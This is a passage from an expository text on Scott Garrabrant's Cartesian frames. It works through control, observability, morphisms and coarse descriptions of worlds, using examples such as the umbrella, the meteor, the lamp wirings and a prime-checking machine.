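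A row inside $S$ is also inside every set that contains $S$, so Ensure is closed under supersets. For example, an agent that can ensure that mammoths exist can also ensure that mammoths or cave bears exist. Prevent is closed under subsets, because a row that avoids $S$ also avoids every subset of $S$. Ctrl is closed under neither, but it is closed under complements, since preventing $S$ is the same as ensuring its complement. Giving the agent more options, or removing environment states, can add members to Ensure, Prevent and Ctrl but never takes any away.

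### The umbrella

Garrabrant's main example has an agent who either carries an umbrella ($u$) or does not ($n$), while the weather is either rain ($r$) or sun ($s$). There are four worlds, $W = \{ur, us, nr, ns\}$, where $ur$ is the world with an umbrella and rain. If the agent has to choose without knowing the weather, the frame is

$$C_1 = \begin{array}{c|cc} & r & s \\ \hline u & ur & us \\ n & nr & ns \end{array}$$

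A property is ensurable here if it contains one of the two rows. Seven properties do: the rows themselves, the four sets of three worlds, and $W$. Only two of the seven are also preventable, so

$$\mathrm{Ctrl}(C_1) = \{\{ur, us\}, \{nr, ns\}\}.$$

These are "the agent has an umbrella" and "the agent has no umbrella". The larger property $\{ur, us, nr\}$, "there is an umbrella or it rains", is ensurable, but it is not preventable because each row contains at least one of its worlds. The smaller property $\{ur\}$ is preventable but not ensurable.

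Now let the agent look outside before choosing. The frame represents this without any input channel. It simply has two more rows, one for carrying the umbrella if and only if it rains and one for carrying it if and only if the sun shines:

$$C_2 = \begin{array}{c|cc} & r & s \\ \hline u & ur & us \\ n & nr & ns \\ u \leftrightarrow r & ur & ns \\ u \leftrightarrow s & nr & us \end{array}$$

Each new row adds one ensurable property, for a total of nine, and each is also controllable:

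$$\mathrm{Ctrl}(C_2) = \{\{ur, us\}, \{nr, ns\}, \{ur, ns\}, \{nr, us\}\}.$$

The property $\{ur, ns\}$ holds when the umbrella matches the weather. The agent in $C_1$ could not ensure it, for the same reason that an agent cannot ensure that the XOR lamp is lit without seeing the other switch.

The matrix of $C_2$ is the same whichever options we treat as basic. We naturally start with $u$ and $n$ and think of the other two as policies built from them, but Garrabrant points out that we could equally start with "match the weather" and "do the opposite of the weather". Always carrying an umbrella would then be the complicated policy, since it means matching the weather when it rains and doing the opposite when the sun shines.

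The same four worlds also support different frames. In one, the sky is the agent and the person is part of its environment. In another, the agent is a bystander with a single option, so the environment determines which world occurs. In a third, the person and the sky together form one agent, and nothing outside it affects which world occurs. The table shows how many properties each agent can ensure and control.

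| Who counts as the agent | Options | Environment states | Ensurable | Controllable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A powerless bystander | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| The person, who cannot see the weather | 2 | 2 | 7 | 2 |
| The sky | 2 | 2 | 7 | 2 |
| The person, who can see the weather | 4 | 2 | 9 | 4 |
| The person and the sky together | 4 | 1 | 15 | 14 |

Swapping agent and environment transposes the matrix and always gives another frame, which Garrabrant calls the *dual* of $C$ and writes as $C^*$. The sky then controls whether it rains in exactly the sense in which the person controlled whether there was an umbrella. So a long list of controllable properties is no evidence that something is an agent in the ordinary sense. The list describes what one side of a division could force if that side were free to choose, and the theory leaves open whether it is.

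### The meteor

The third version of the example causes trouble for the definition of control. Garrabrant adds an environment state in which a meteor hits the earth before the agent is born. There is then no question of who carries what, so every option leads to the same new world, $m$:

$$C_3 = \begin{array}{c|ccc} & r & s & m \\ \hline u & ur & us & m \\ n & nr & ns & m \\ u \leftrightarrow r & ur & ns & m \\ u \leftrightarrow s & nr & us & m \end{array}$$

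Every row contains $m$, so every ensurable property must contain it too. The ensurable properties of $C_3$ are the nine from $C_2$ with $m$ added to each. A preventable property must contain no world from at least one row, so it cannot contain $m$. No property is therefore both ensurable and preventable, and $\mathrm{Ctrl}(C_3)$ is empty, although the agent can still ensure that it has an umbrella *unless* a meteor strikes and can still prevent itself from having one.

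The result also holds for events less drastic than a meteor. If $S$ is controllable, one row lies inside $S$ and another lies outside it, so every column contains both a world with $S$ and a world without it. An agent therefore controls a property only if its choice makes a difference to that property in *every* environment state, however unlikely, because frames have no probabilities. For example, a person planning to take an umbrella tomorrow might die in the night. If the frame has a column for that, the person does not control whether they take the umbrella. If the frame included every such column, the person would control few of the things we ordinarily think people can control.

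Garrabrant finds the result counter-intuitive and offers two ways around it. One is to count a property as the agent's output if it is ensurable, or perhaps if it is either ensurable or preventable, rather than requiring both. The umbrella then counts as an output, but the definition is too broad because inevitable properties are also ensurable.

The better reply is an operation called *assume*, which deletes columns. *Cartesian Frames Definitions*, a list of the definitions in Garrabrant's sequence, gives it for any property $S$:

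$$\mathrm{Assume}_S(C) = (A, F, \star), \quad F = \{e \in E : \forall a \in A\ \ a \cdot e \in S\}, \quad a \star e = a \cdot e.$$

The new frame keeps only the environment states in which $S$ holds whatever the agent does. If $S$ is "no meteor", the third column goes and the matrix is that of $C_2$ again. The agent regains control of the same four properties. (Strictly, each of the four also has a twin that includes $m$, but no entry of the matrix is $m$ any longer, so the twins differ only over a world that cannot occur.)

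This makes precise the earlier remark that one can leave power cuts off the list when asking what a light switch can do. It also identifies exactly when the agent's switch makes a difference, which the lamp table had to record in a separate column. The AND lamp becomes controllable if we assume that the other switch $e$ is up, and the OR lamp if we assume that $e$ is down. The XOR lamp becomes controllable under either assumption, and the lamp wired to $e$ alone under neither.

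However, control now depends on the assumption, so someone who assumes enough can make an agent look as powerful as they like. With only one column left, the agent controls every property that its options disagree about in that column. In the extreme case, no column satisfies the assumption. For example, neither column of $C_1$ lies entirely within "the agent has an umbrella", so assuming this property leaves no environment states. Every row is then empty and lies trivially both inside and outside every set, so the agent "controls" every property, even the impossible one that contains no worlds. A claim of control under an assumption is therefore only as good as the reasons for the assumption, which must come from outside the matrix. In the meteor example, the assumption is easy to justify, because anyone wondering whether to carry an umbrella has already been born.

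### When one agent can play in place of another

Giving the agent a view of the weather seemed to make it stronger, and adding the meteor seemed to make it weaker. Frames have a general way of making such comparisons. Alongside $C$, take a second frame $D$ that has options $B$, environment states $F$ and outcome function $\star$. A *morphism* from $C$ to $D$ consists of one function, $g$, from $A$ to $B$ and another, $h$, from $F$ back to $E$. The two must fit together so that

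$$g(a) \star f = a \cdot h(f)$$

whichever option $a$ the agent of $C$ picks and whichever state $f$ the environment of $D$ is in. A morphism lets the agent of $C$ play in place of the agent of $D$. The first agent picks an option $a$ as though it were still at home in $C$, and $g$ translates that into an option of $D$. Meanwhile, $h$ translates each state of $D$'s environment into a state that could have occurred in $C$. The equation guarantees that both descriptions give the same world. Options are translated forwards and environment states backwards.

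Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate this with a driver who chooses between a seaside road and a highway. The worlds are numbers for how much she likes the outcome. The seaside road gives 1 in rain, 5 under cloud and 7 in sun, and the highway always gives 5. She then discovers a country road that always gives 6. In one morphism from the old frame to the new one, $g$ matches each old road with itself and $h$ matches each kind of weather with itself. A driver who has never heard of the country road can still handle the new problem by driving as she did before.

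The replacement agent uses only options that $D$'s agent already has, so $D$'s agent can guarantee whatever $C$'s agent can.

1. Suppose that $S$ is ensurable in $C$. Then some option $a$ satisfies $a \cdot e \in S$ for every $e$ in $E$.
2. Take the option $g(a)$ in $D$, and let $f$ be any state of $D$'s environment. By the definition of a morphism, $g(a) \star f = a \cdot h(f)$.
3. Since $h(f)$ is one of the states in $E$, the world $a \cdot h(f)$ lies in $S$. So $g(a)$ makes $S$ true in every state of $D$'s environment, and $S$ is ensurable in $D$.

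The same proof, with "outside $S$" in place of "in $S$", works for preventable properties, and the result therefore holds for controllable ones. The theorem also gives a quick way to show that no morphism exists. The driver who knows the country road can ensure an outcome of at least 6, and the driver who doesn't know it cannot, so there is no morphism from the new frame back to the old one.

In *Controllables and Observables, Revisited*, the fourth post of the sequence, Garrabrant turns the theorem into a definition. Let $1_S$ be the frame of an agent who has only one option and a guarantee that the world will be in $S$. Then $S$ is ensurable in $C$ exactly when there is a morphism from $1_S$ to $C$. The morphism sends that one option to a row of $C$, and the equation forces every world in that row to be in $S$.

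Morphisms contain more information than lists of ensurable properties. The XOR lamp and the lamp wired to $e$ alone show this when the worlds record only whether the lamp is on. Neither agent can ensure or prevent light, but a morphism exists from the $e$-alone frame to the XOR frame. It sends both options to "down" and leaves the other switch as it is, which works because an XOR lamp whose first switch stays down follows the second. There is no morphism in the other direction, because the two options always give the same result in the $e$-alone frame and opposite results in every state of the XOR frame. By this comparison, the agent at the XOR lamp is strictly stronger, even though it can't ensure any more properties.

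"Stronger" is only a rough description. Morphisms run in both directions between the AND lamp and a lamp that never lights, because either side can keep the AND lamp off by keeping its own switch down. A stronger agent is also not always better off. Deleting the sunny column from the driver's problem counts as strengthening her, since she has one fewer state to guard against, but it also removes the outcome she likes best.

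### Removing duplicate rows and columns

Suppose the agent can carry the umbrella in the left hand or the right, and the description of each world leaves out which hand it uses. The matrix then has two identical rows, which Garrabrant and colleagues regard as the same act because they always lead to the same outcome. Formally, two options $a_0$ and $a_1$ are equivalent if $a_0 \cdot e = a_1 \cdot e$ for every environment state $e$, and two environment states are equivalent if they give the same world for every option. Merging equivalent rows and equivalent columns gives the *biextensional collapse* of the frame. Two frames are *biextensionally equivalent* if their collapses are the same matrix, apart from the labels and order of the rows and columns.

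The theory treats equivalent frames as interchangeable. They have the same ensurable, preventable and controllable properties, since a duplicate row cannot guarantee anything that the original does not. The number of options listed for an agent therefore does not measure its power, because anyone can split one option into several with the same results.

If the worlds again record only whether the lamp is on, the collapse separates all six wirings from the lamp table:

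- The lamp wired to $a$ alone shrinks to two rows and one column.
- The lamp wired to $e$ alone shrinks to one row and two columns.
- The lamp that is always on shrinks to a single entry.
- The AND, OR and XOR lamps keep all four entries, which differ from one lamp to the next.

More than one row remains exactly when two of the agent's options give different worlds in at least one environment state. Counting the remaining rows therefore shows whether the agent's choice ever matters, which the tests for ensuring and preventing could not do. But the count depends on how much detail the worlds include. If the worlds also included the switch positions, no two rows would be identical in any of these frames.

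### Letting one side choose the frame

Two frames over the same worlds can also combine into a larger one. In the *sum* $C \oplus D$, the agent chooses which frame to play, so its options are those of $C$ together with those of $D$, and each environment state pairs a state from $C$ with a state from $D$. In the *product* $C \mathbin{\&} D$, the environment chooses the frame, and each of the agent's options pairs an option from $C$ with an option from $D$. The second umbrella frame is a product, as Garrabrant showed in a talk in October 2020. It always rains in one factor and is always sunny in the other. Each of the agent's four options pairs a plan for rain with a plan for sun.

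An agent can ensure a property in a sum if it can ensure it in either part, except in a degenerate case with no options and no environment states. In a product, it must be able to ensure the property in both parts. This is why $C_2$ has nine ensurable properties. A property is ensurable in the rainy frame if it contains $ur$, $nr$ or both, which gives three possibilities. The sunny frame also gives three, so there are $3 \times 3 = 9$ combinations.

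Control does not follow the rule for sums. Garrabrant at first claimed that it did, but withdrew the claim after a reader posted a counterexample. The counterexample is the OR lamp and the AND lamp with different labels. The agent can guarantee light but not darkness from the OR lamp, and darkness but not light from the AND lamp, so it controls neither. An agent that can choose which lamp to use can guarantee either result, so it controls whether there is light.

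### Frames are games without payoffs

Mathematicians already knew these objects as *Chu spaces*, and Garrabrant says so in his first post. The new name marks his interpretation of them as agents. Even reading them as contests between two sides was not new. Lafont and Streicher (1991), in *Games semantics for linear logic*, defined a game as a set of strategies, a set of "co-strategies" and an evaluation of each pair, which is the same triple as a frame. (Linear logic is a logic that treats assumptions as resources that a proof uses up, and Garrabrant takes his symbols for sums and products from it.)

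Economists had also connected Chu spaces with game forms. Vannucci (2004), in *On Game Formats and Chu Spaces*, argued that virtually all standard game formats can be represented as Chu spaces. Unlike Garrabrant's matrices, those in Vannucci's *Categories of Games and Chu Spaces* (2024) have a row for each complete combination of strategies and a column for each outcome, and each entry records only whether that combination leads to that outcome. The first umbrella frame would become a four-by-four table of yeses and noes.

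Garrabrant's matrix is closer to the way game theorists usually draw a game. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* compares a frame with the normal form of a game and shows that replacing each world with the two sides' payoffs turns the frame into that form. The paper does not mention effectivity functions. Nobody appears to have stated the connection between the two theories, but it follows directly from the definitions. If the only players are an agent with strategies $A$ and an environment with strategies $E$, Vannucci's formula for the agent's α-powers is the formula for $\mathrm{Ensure}(C)$. Likewise, $\mathrm{Ensure}(C^*)$ lists the environment's α-powers. The agent has β-power for $S$ if every column contains a world in $S$, which means that $S$ is not in $\mathrm{Prevent}(C^*)$.

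A game with more players gives one frame for each coalition of players that can be treated as the agent, with the remaining players in the environment. Four rows of the earlier table form such a family, with frames for the empty coalition (the bystander), the person, the sky, and the person and sky together. An effectivity function gives the list of properties each coalition can ensure, without the matrices.

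Because a Cartesian frame keeps its matrix of worlds, its list of ensurable properties always comes from an actual matrix. This avoids the problem with Pauly's theorem, which was refuted by lists of powers that belonged to no possible game.

Garrabrant's theory keeps the old definition of control, and he says he cares more about the new perspective than about the mathematics. His main addition is a different order of explanation. A game form fixes its players at the start, and no player can be part of another, but frames over the same worlds can overlap. The theory can therefore compare a person with a committee the person belongs to, and treat the person as a subagent of the committee.

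Garrabrant also wants to derive features that a dualistic model assumes. Game theorists can describe a game as a tree that shows who moves when and what each player knows at that point. Converting the tree into a matrix turns whole policies into rows and removes all explicit mention of time and knowledge. Garrabrant tries to reverse the conversion to find out how much of the tree the pattern of worlds still determines. The umbrella frames show that at least some of the tree can be recovered. The rows of $C_2$ include every way of making the umbrella depend on the rain, which is enough to tell that the agent sees the weather before it chooses, even though nothing in $C_2$ is labelled as an observation.

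## Why an agent cannot control what it observes, and when an outcome is inevitable

A person who can see whether it is raining has an option for every way of making the decision to carry an umbrella depend on the rain. Garrabrant generalizes this into a definition of observation, in which an agent observes a property if it can make its choice depend on that property in every possible way. The definition does not mention senses or signals, so it suits a theory in which agents have no input channels. It implies that, apart from one degenerate case, no agent can control a property that it observes. It also implies that an agent can both observe and ensure a property only if that property is inevitable.

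### Observing as choosing conditionally

Let $S$ be a property, and let $a_0$ and $a_1$ be any two options. A third option $a$ carries out the plan "do $a_0$ if $S$ holds, and $a_1$ if it does not" when, for every environment state $e$,

- $a \cdot e = a_0 \cdot e$ if $a \cdot e$ lies in $S$, and
- $a \cdot e = a_1 \cdot e$ if $a \cdot e$ lies outside $S$.

In his talk of October 2020, Garrabrant writes $\mathrm{if}(S, a_0, a_1)$ for the set of options that carry out this plan. The property $S$ is *observable* if the agent has such an option for every pair:

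$$\mathrm{Obs}(C) = \{S \subseteq W : \forall a_0, a_1 \in A\ \ \exists a \in A\ \ a \in \mathrm{if}(S, a_0, a_1)\}$$

The plan depends on whether $S$ holds in the world that $a$ brings about, not in the world that $a_0$ or $a_1$ would have brought about. The difference matters when the agent can influence whether $S$ holds, but not when $S$ is about rain, which falls or doesn't fall whatever the agent carries.

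Rain is observable for the person who sees the weather. For example, if $a_0$ is "always carry the umbrella" and $a_1$ is "never carry it", the plan is to carry it only in rain, which is one of the person's four options. A person who can't see the weather lacks that option, so rain is not observable for them. They observe only the set of all worlds and the empty set. Every agent observes these two, because the plan is then just to always do $a_0$ or always do $a_1$.

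An agent that observes $S$ and $T$ also observes "not $S$", "$S$ or $T$" and "$S$ and $T$". For "$S$ or $T$", the agent has an option $b$ that does $a_0$ if $T$ holds and $a_1$ otherwise. It also has an option that does $a_0$ if $S$ holds and $b$ otherwise, and this option does $a_0$ if "$S$ or $T$" holds and $a_1$ otherwise. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* points out that agent models usually distinguish an agent's immediate sensory data from other things it might know. Here, anything that follows logically from what the agent observes is also observable.

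If there are finitely many worlds, the observable properties are all the combinations of some basic alternatives. The sighted person has two alternatives, rain and sun, so they can observe $2^2 = 4$ properties. Adding the meteor that strikes before the person is born gives a third alternative and $2^3 = 8$ observable properties. One of these is "a meteor strikes", which is odd because the person is never there to see it. It counts as observable because all the person's options have the same result in that environment state, so any option carries out any plan there.

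### The self-defeating plan

Both theorems follow from the lemma that if $S$ is observable, every column of the matrix lies entirely inside $S$ or entirely outside it. To prove this, suppose that $S$ is observable but the column for some state $e$ contains worlds both inside and outside $S$.

1. Some option $a_{\text{in}}$ then gives a world inside $S$ when the environment is in state $e$, and some option $a_{\text{out}}$ gives a world outside $S$.
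2. Since $S$ is observable, the agent has an option $a$ that carries out the plan "do $a_{\text{out}}$ if $S$ holds, and $a_{\text{in}}$ if it does not". In state $e$, this means making $S$ false if it is true and true if it is false.
3. If $a \cdot e$ lies in $S$, then $a \cdot e = a_{\text{out}} \cdot e$, which lies outside $S$. If $a \cdot e$ lies outside $S$, then $a \cdot e = a_{\text{in}} \cdot e$, which lies inside $S$. Both cases are contradictory, so no such column exists.

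Rohin Shah, who summarised the theory in his *Alignment Newsletter*, compares the contradiction to the sentence "this sentence is false". No option could carry out this plan, even one the agent lacks. Suppose someone hands the agent a note that always correctly predicts whether it will take an umbrella. If the agent did the opposite of what the note predicts, the note would be wrong. So if the note is infallible, the agent cannot be free to respond to it in every way, even if it can read every word.

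### Observing, controlling and ensuring

The first theorem is that no property is both observable and controllable if there is at least one environment state. If $S$ is controllable, one row lies entirely inside $S$ and another lies entirely outside it. Any column meets both rows, so it contains a world in $S$ and a world outside it, and by the lemma $S$ is not observable.

The theorem requires at least one environment state because its proof uses a column. An agent with options but no environment states trivially controls every property. It also observes every property, since there is no state in which any of its plans could fail. *Controllables and Observables, Revisited* proves a slightly stronger version, in which frames of this kind are the only exception.

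The second theorem concerns agents that can ensure a property but perhaps not prevent it. The *image* of a frame is the set of worlds that appear somewhere in its matrix:

$$\mathrm{Image}(C) = \{w \in W : \exists a \in A\ \ \exists e \in E\ \ a \cdot e = w\}$$

A property $S$ is inevitable exactly when it contains the whole image. The theorem is that $S$ is both observable and ensurable if and only if it is inevitable and the agent has at least one option.

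First, suppose that $S$ is observable and ensurable. Some row lies wholly inside $S$, so the agent has an option and every column contains a world in $S$. By the lemma, every column then lies wholly inside $S$, so $S$ is inevitable. Conversely, suppose that $S$ is inevitable and the agent has an option, which it needs in order to ensure anything. Any option ensures $S$ because $S$ always holds. For the same reason, $S$ is observable: given any options $a_0$ and $a_1$, $a_0$ itself carries out the plan "do $a_0$ if $S$ holds, and $a_1$ if it does not".

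The same argument applied to "not $S$" shows that a property is both observable and preventable only if it never holds. So if an agent observes a property that may or may not hold, the agent can neither ensure nor prevent that property. In Wang's terms, the agent has full inability over it.

This is consistent with everyday experience. A person who switches on a lamp can see that it is on, but the light comes too late to affect the decision to press the switch and can affect only later decisions. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* takes this as a hint of an arrow of time, in which the facts an agent observes come before the facts it controls.

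This is also consistent with control theory, where Rowell (2004) defines observability as the ability to work out a system's initial state from a finite record of its output. A steerable cart on a track is also observable in this sense if someone tracks its position, because changes in position reveal its velocity. nLab's *controllability and observability* treats systems with both properties as an ordinary case for controller design. An engineer's controller responds to where the cart has been and changes where it goes next, so it never has to make the same fact both true and false.

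### The lamps again

Observability distinguishes the lamps that the tests for ensuring and preventing could not tell apart. In the next table, each possible world specifies only whether the lamp is on, and the property is "lamp on".

| The lamp is on when | Ensurable | Preventable | Observable |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* is up (*a* alone) | yes | yes | no |
| both are up (AND) | no | yes | no |
| at least one is up (OR) | yes | no | no |
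| exactly one is up (XOR) | no | no | no |
| *e* is up (*e* alone) | no | no | yes |
| in every case (always on) | yes | no | yes |
| in no case (never on) | no | yes | yes |

The OR lamp and the lamp that is always on differ only in whether light is observable. When $e$ is down, the OR lamp is lit with one setting of the agent's switch and dark with the other, so that column is mixed and light is not observable. Each column for the lamp that is always on contains only light. Its light is ensurable and observable, and therefore inevitable.

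The same is true of the XOR lamp and the lamp wired to $e$ alone. Both columns of the XOR lamp are mixed, so light is not observable. When the lamp is wired to $e$ alone, each column is wholly light or wholly dark, so the agent's two settings have the same results. Either setting therefore carries out every conditional plan, which makes light observable.

If we ignore which position of a switch is called "up", every wiring of two switches matches one of these seven rows, and no two rows give the same three answers. Three yes-or-no tests allow eight combinations, but the first theorem rules out "yes, yes, yes".

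With only two possible worlds, an observable lamp is one that the agent's switch never affects. This equivalence depends on the worlds leaving out the switch positions. If they included them, the agent at the lamp wired to $e$ alone would need an option that puts its own switch up only when the lamp is on. It has no such option, so light would no longer be observable.

### Unpreventable and inevitable

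"The agent cannot prevent it" and "it is inevitable" are easy to confuse. In symbols, they differ in one quantifier:

$$\text{unpreventable: } \forall a\ \exists e\ (a \cdot e \in S) \qquad\qquad \text{inevitable: } \forall a\ \forall e\ (a \cdot e \in S)$$

The meteor strike is unpreventable but not inevitable. It appears in every row of the matrix, so no option guarantees that the meteor misses, but it happens in only one of the three environment states. The light from the always-on lamp is inevitable because every combination of the two switches produces it.

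Calling an unpreventable event inevitable can lead to bad decisions. A householder cannot prevent burglary in the strict sense, because any lock might fail to stop some burglar. But a lock stops other burglars, so the householder still has a reason to fit one. Likewise, an agent that wants the OR lamp to be off can't guarantee it, but should put its switch down in case the other switch is down too. No setting of the switch would help with the lamp that is always on.

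The agent cannot influence whether the meteor strikes, even though the strike is not inevitable. The property "a meteor strikes" is observable, so each environment state determines whether the meteor strikes, whatever the agent does. If we keep only the column in which it strikes, the strike becomes inevitable in the smaller frame, much as an open question becomes settled over time in STIT logic.

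The choice of who counts as the agent affects inevitability less than it affects control. Transposing a matrix swaps the agent and the environment but does not change which worlds appear in it, so whatever is inevitable for one is inevitable for the other. All five frames in the earlier umbrella table contain the same four worlds, and the only inevitable property in each frame is the set of all four, although the number of ensurable properties ranges from 1 to 15.

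### Two extreme agents

Two of those umbrella frames are extreme cases of the trade-off between observation and control. The bystander controls none of the 16 sets of worlds but observes all of them, because every plan amounts to taking its only option. The person and the sky together control 14 of the sets but observe only the empty set and the set of all worlds, because any other set contains some but not all of the worlds in their frame's single column.

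A new option can therefore make an agent less observant. A person whose only option is to carry an umbrella, whatever the weather, observes all 16 properties. If this person gains the option of never carrying it, only two properties remain observable. Adding the two options that depend on the weather raises the number to four. Removing environment states, by contrast, never makes an observable property unobservable.

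In *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant answers the objection that this is a strange use of "observe" by explaining that his theory is about what choices an agent can make. The closest thing to an input in such a theory is whatever the agent can condition its choices on, which depends on its set of options. An agent with one option satisfies every condition vacuously, while an agent with too much power could use it to falsify whatever it was conditioning on. If observing something instead meant being able to go and look, an agent that can do anything would surely see everything, and it would be natural to call the powerless bystander blind.

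The reply explains why the definition has these results, but the word "observe" remains misleading. If a prisoner at a window and a prisoner in a dark cell have the same single option, the definition treats both as observing the rain. It also treats a stone as observing everything. So unless an agent has options that differ in ways that matter, observability is not evidence that it receives information.

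### An all-or-nothing test

Shah calls observability a "very black-or-white criterion", because one missing conditional plan is enough to make a property unobservable. Suppose a person can carry an umbrella always, never, or only when it rains, but cannot carry one only when it is dry. This person can respond to rain, yet rain is not observable because that last plan is missing. Similarly, a single meteor column took away all control.

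Imperfect information causes the same problem. Suppose a person cannot see the sky but hears a forecast that is right 99 days in 100. No option lets the person match the umbrella to the weather on days when the forecast is wrong, so rain is not observable, however rare those days are. Garrabrant keeps this definition for its simplicity but mentions a looser notion, in which an agent can *distinguish* one property from another without being able to sort every world into one or the other. In this looser sense, the person can distinguish correctly forecast rain from correctly forecast sun.

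Shah also explains that the column lemma gives a necessary condition for observability, but not a sufficient one. An observable property must be completely under the environment's control, meaning that the environment state alone settles whether it holds. (The wording is Shah's, and he is not sure that Garrabrant would accept it.) For the person who can't see the weather, the sky alone settles whether it rains, so each column is wholly rainy or wholly sunny. Rain is still not observable, because the person has no options that depend on it.

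### Splitting the agent in two

Garrabrant eventually gave eight definitions of observability and argued that they are equivalent. One of them, which *Controllables and Observables, Revisited* introduces, divides the agent into two parts. One part decides what to do in worlds where $S$ holds and has a promise that $S$ will hold. The other decides what to do in the remaining worlds and has the opposite promise. The property is observable exactly when putting the parts back together gives the original frame, apart from duplicate rows and columns:

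$$C \simeq \mathrm{Assume}_S(C) \mathbin{\&} \mathrm{Assume}_{W \setminus S}(C)$$

Here $\&$ is the product, in which the environment chooses which part has to act. When $S$ is rain and the person sees the weather, the product gives back the original frame. When the person can't see the weather, each part has two options, so the product has $2 \times 2 = 4$. The two extra options are the conditional ones the person lacked, so the product differs from the original frame and rain is not observable. If $S$ is "the person has an umbrella", both assumptions delete all the columns, and recombining the parts cannot restore them.

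Another definition describes the agent as a team of two members who act together, neither of whom receives a promise about the world. One can affect the result only in worlds where $S$ holds, and the other only in worlds where it does not. For example, one member's choice about carrying the umbrella takes effect only if it rains, and the other's only if the sun shines.

A commenter found that these two definitions conflict for a frame that has no options and no environment states. Under the original definition, an agent without options observes everything, because there are no pairs of options to test. The definition with promises gives the same result, since splitting and recombining an empty matrix leaves it empty. But the operation that forms a team turns the empty matrix into a frame with one environment state, so the version of the team definition that builds the members from the original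 frame gives a different result. The commenter confirmed that the definitions agree if agents with no options are made an explicit exception, which changes nothing for other agents.

Garrabrant prefers the team definition, although it is more complicated, because he thinks it works better when observation is only approximate. Under the definition with promises, an agent that observes rain treats sunny worlds as though they did not exist, while under the team definition it treats them as worlds that its present choice cannot affect. The two views are equivalent when observation is perfect. But if the agent relies on a forecast that is right 99 days in 100, the promise of rain is sometimes false, while it is still nearly true that the agent's choice on hearing "rain" has no effect on sunny days.

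## How control changes with the description, the division and time

Anyone who draws up a matrix of options and environment states has to decide how much detail each possible world includes, which choices belong to the agent, and when the agent starts choosing. Each decision can change what the agent controls. Garrabrant's theory has an operation for revising each decision, so we can work out which conclusions about control still hold after the revision.

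### Coarse and fine worlds

A description of a room could record the exact physical state of everything in it, or just where the furniture stands. A function $p$ connects the two descriptions by taking each fine world in a set $W$ to the coarse world in a smaller set $V$ that it belongs to. *Functors and Coarse Worlds*, the fifth post in Garrabrant's sequence, extends $p$ to whole frames by applying it to every entry of the matrix:

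$$p^\circ(A, E, \cdot) = (A, E, \star), \qquad a \star e = p(a \cdot e).$$

The options and environment states stay the same. $V$ is a *coarse description* of $W$ if every coarse world corresponds to at least one fine world.

Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of an agent who either asks for chocolate or doesn't. There may or may not be any chocolate, and the alternative is an orange or an apple. In full detail, the frame is

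$$\begin{array}{l|cccc} & \text{orange only} & \text{apple only} & \text{orange, chocolate} & \text{apple, chocolate} \\ \hline \text{ask} & \text{orange} & \text{apple} & \text{chocolate} & \text{chocolate} \\ \text{don't ask} & \text{orange} & \text{apple} & \text{orange} & \text{apple} \end{array}$$

Now suppose that the worlds record only how much the agent enjoys the snack, which is 3 for chocolate and 2 for either fruit. The kind of fruit no longer matters, and merging duplicate columns leaves

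$$\begin{array}{l|cc} & \text{no chocolate} & \text{chocolate} \\ \hline \text{ask} & 2 & 3 \\ \text{don't ask} & 2 & 2 \end{array}$$

A coarse description can therefore make different frames equivalent. It never makes equivalent frames different.

If an agent can ensure a property in a fine description of the world, it can also ensure the corresponding property in a coarser one. Let $S$ be a property of fine worlds and $T$ a property of coarse worlds, such that a fine world $w$ is in $S$ if and only if its coarse version $p(w)$ is in $T$. A row of the fine matrix then lies inside $S$ exactly when the same row of the coarse matrix lies inside $T$. So $S$ is ensurable in the fine frame if and only if $T$ is ensurable in the coarse one, and the same holds for preventability and controllability. If $T$ contains the coarse version of every world in $S$ and some other worlds too, $T$ is still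 ensurable whenever $S$ is, but the converse may fail.

An agent can nevertheless control something under a fine description and nothing under a coarse one. Rohin Shah shows this with a deliberately unnatural agent, the Earth's atmosphere, which "chooses" whether to trap sunlight. In its environment, the ice sheets either melt or don't. The fine worlds record both facts, so there are four of them. The coarse worlds record only whether the climate is hot, neutral or cool:

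| | Ice melts | Ice does not melt |
|---|---|---|
| Atmosphere traps sunlight | hot | neutral |
| Atmosphere does not trap sunlight | neutral | cool |

With four fine worlds, the atmosphere controls "sunlight is trapped", because one row lies entirely inside that property and the other entirely outside it. With three coarse worlds, it controls nothing, because both rows contain "neutral" and so no property can include all of one row and none of the other. "Hot" behaves like the AND lamp from the earlier table, which the agent can prevent but not ensure, "neutral or warmer" like the OR lamp, and "neutral" like the XOR lamp.

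The atmosphere is as powerful as before, but "sunlight is trapped" is no longer a property, because the coarse world "neutral" covers one fine world in which sunlight is trapped and another in which it isn't. By the matching result, coarsening can remove an agent's control of a property only if the property can't be expressed in terms of the coarse worlds. We can therefore conclude little from a finding that an agent controls nothing until we know which distinctions the worlds leave out.

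Garrabrant and colleagues connect coarse descriptions with a problem that the statistician Leonard Savage raised about "small worlds". People make decisions using simplified models, and it is hard to see what could guarantee that the best act in a simplified model is also best in a more detailed one. In frames, an option that ensures a coarse property also ensures the matching property in full detail, so a simplified model is enough to show that an option ensures such a property. Frames do not solve Savage's problem, because they do not rank acts.

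This holds only if the simplified model is a coarse description of the detailed one. The umbrella frame without the meteor is not a coarse description of the frame with the meteor, because it leaves out an environment state. The *assume* operation, which deletes columns, turns the frame with the meteor into the one without it, and a guarantee that depends on an assumption can fail when the assumption is false.

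### The machine that heats up when it thinks

Observability carries over in one direction only. If an agent can observe a property under a fine description, it can observe the matching property under a coarse one, since an option that carries out a conditional plan in every detail also carries it out when some details are ignored. The converse is false, and Garrabrant's counterexample is a machine that has to say whether a number is prime. Working out the answer takes a lot of energy and makes the machine hot. It can also answer without thinking and stay cool, or waste energy for no reason and then give a fixed answer. It has six strategies in all:

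| Strategy | The number is prime | The number is not prime |
|---|---|---|
| Work it out and answer correctly | right, hot | right, hot |
| Work it out and answer incorrectly | wrong, hot | wrong, hot |
| Say "prime" without thinking | right, cool | wrong, cool |
| Say "not prime" without thinking | wrong, cool | right, cool |
| Waste energy and say "prime" | right, hot | wrong, hot |
| Waste energy and say "not prime" | wrong, hot | right, hot |

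Each world also includes whether the number is prime. To observe this, the machine needs an option for every conditional plan, including "do what the third strategy does if the number is prime, and what the fourth does if it is not". That option would give the right answer and leave the machine cool in both columns. No row has these results, so the machine cannot observe whether the number is prime.

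If the worlds leave out the temperature, the last two rows duplicate the two above them. The remaining four rows are right in both columns, wrong in both, right only for primes, and right only for other numbers. This pattern matches the options of the person who sees the weather before deciding whether to take an umbrella, and primality is now observable.

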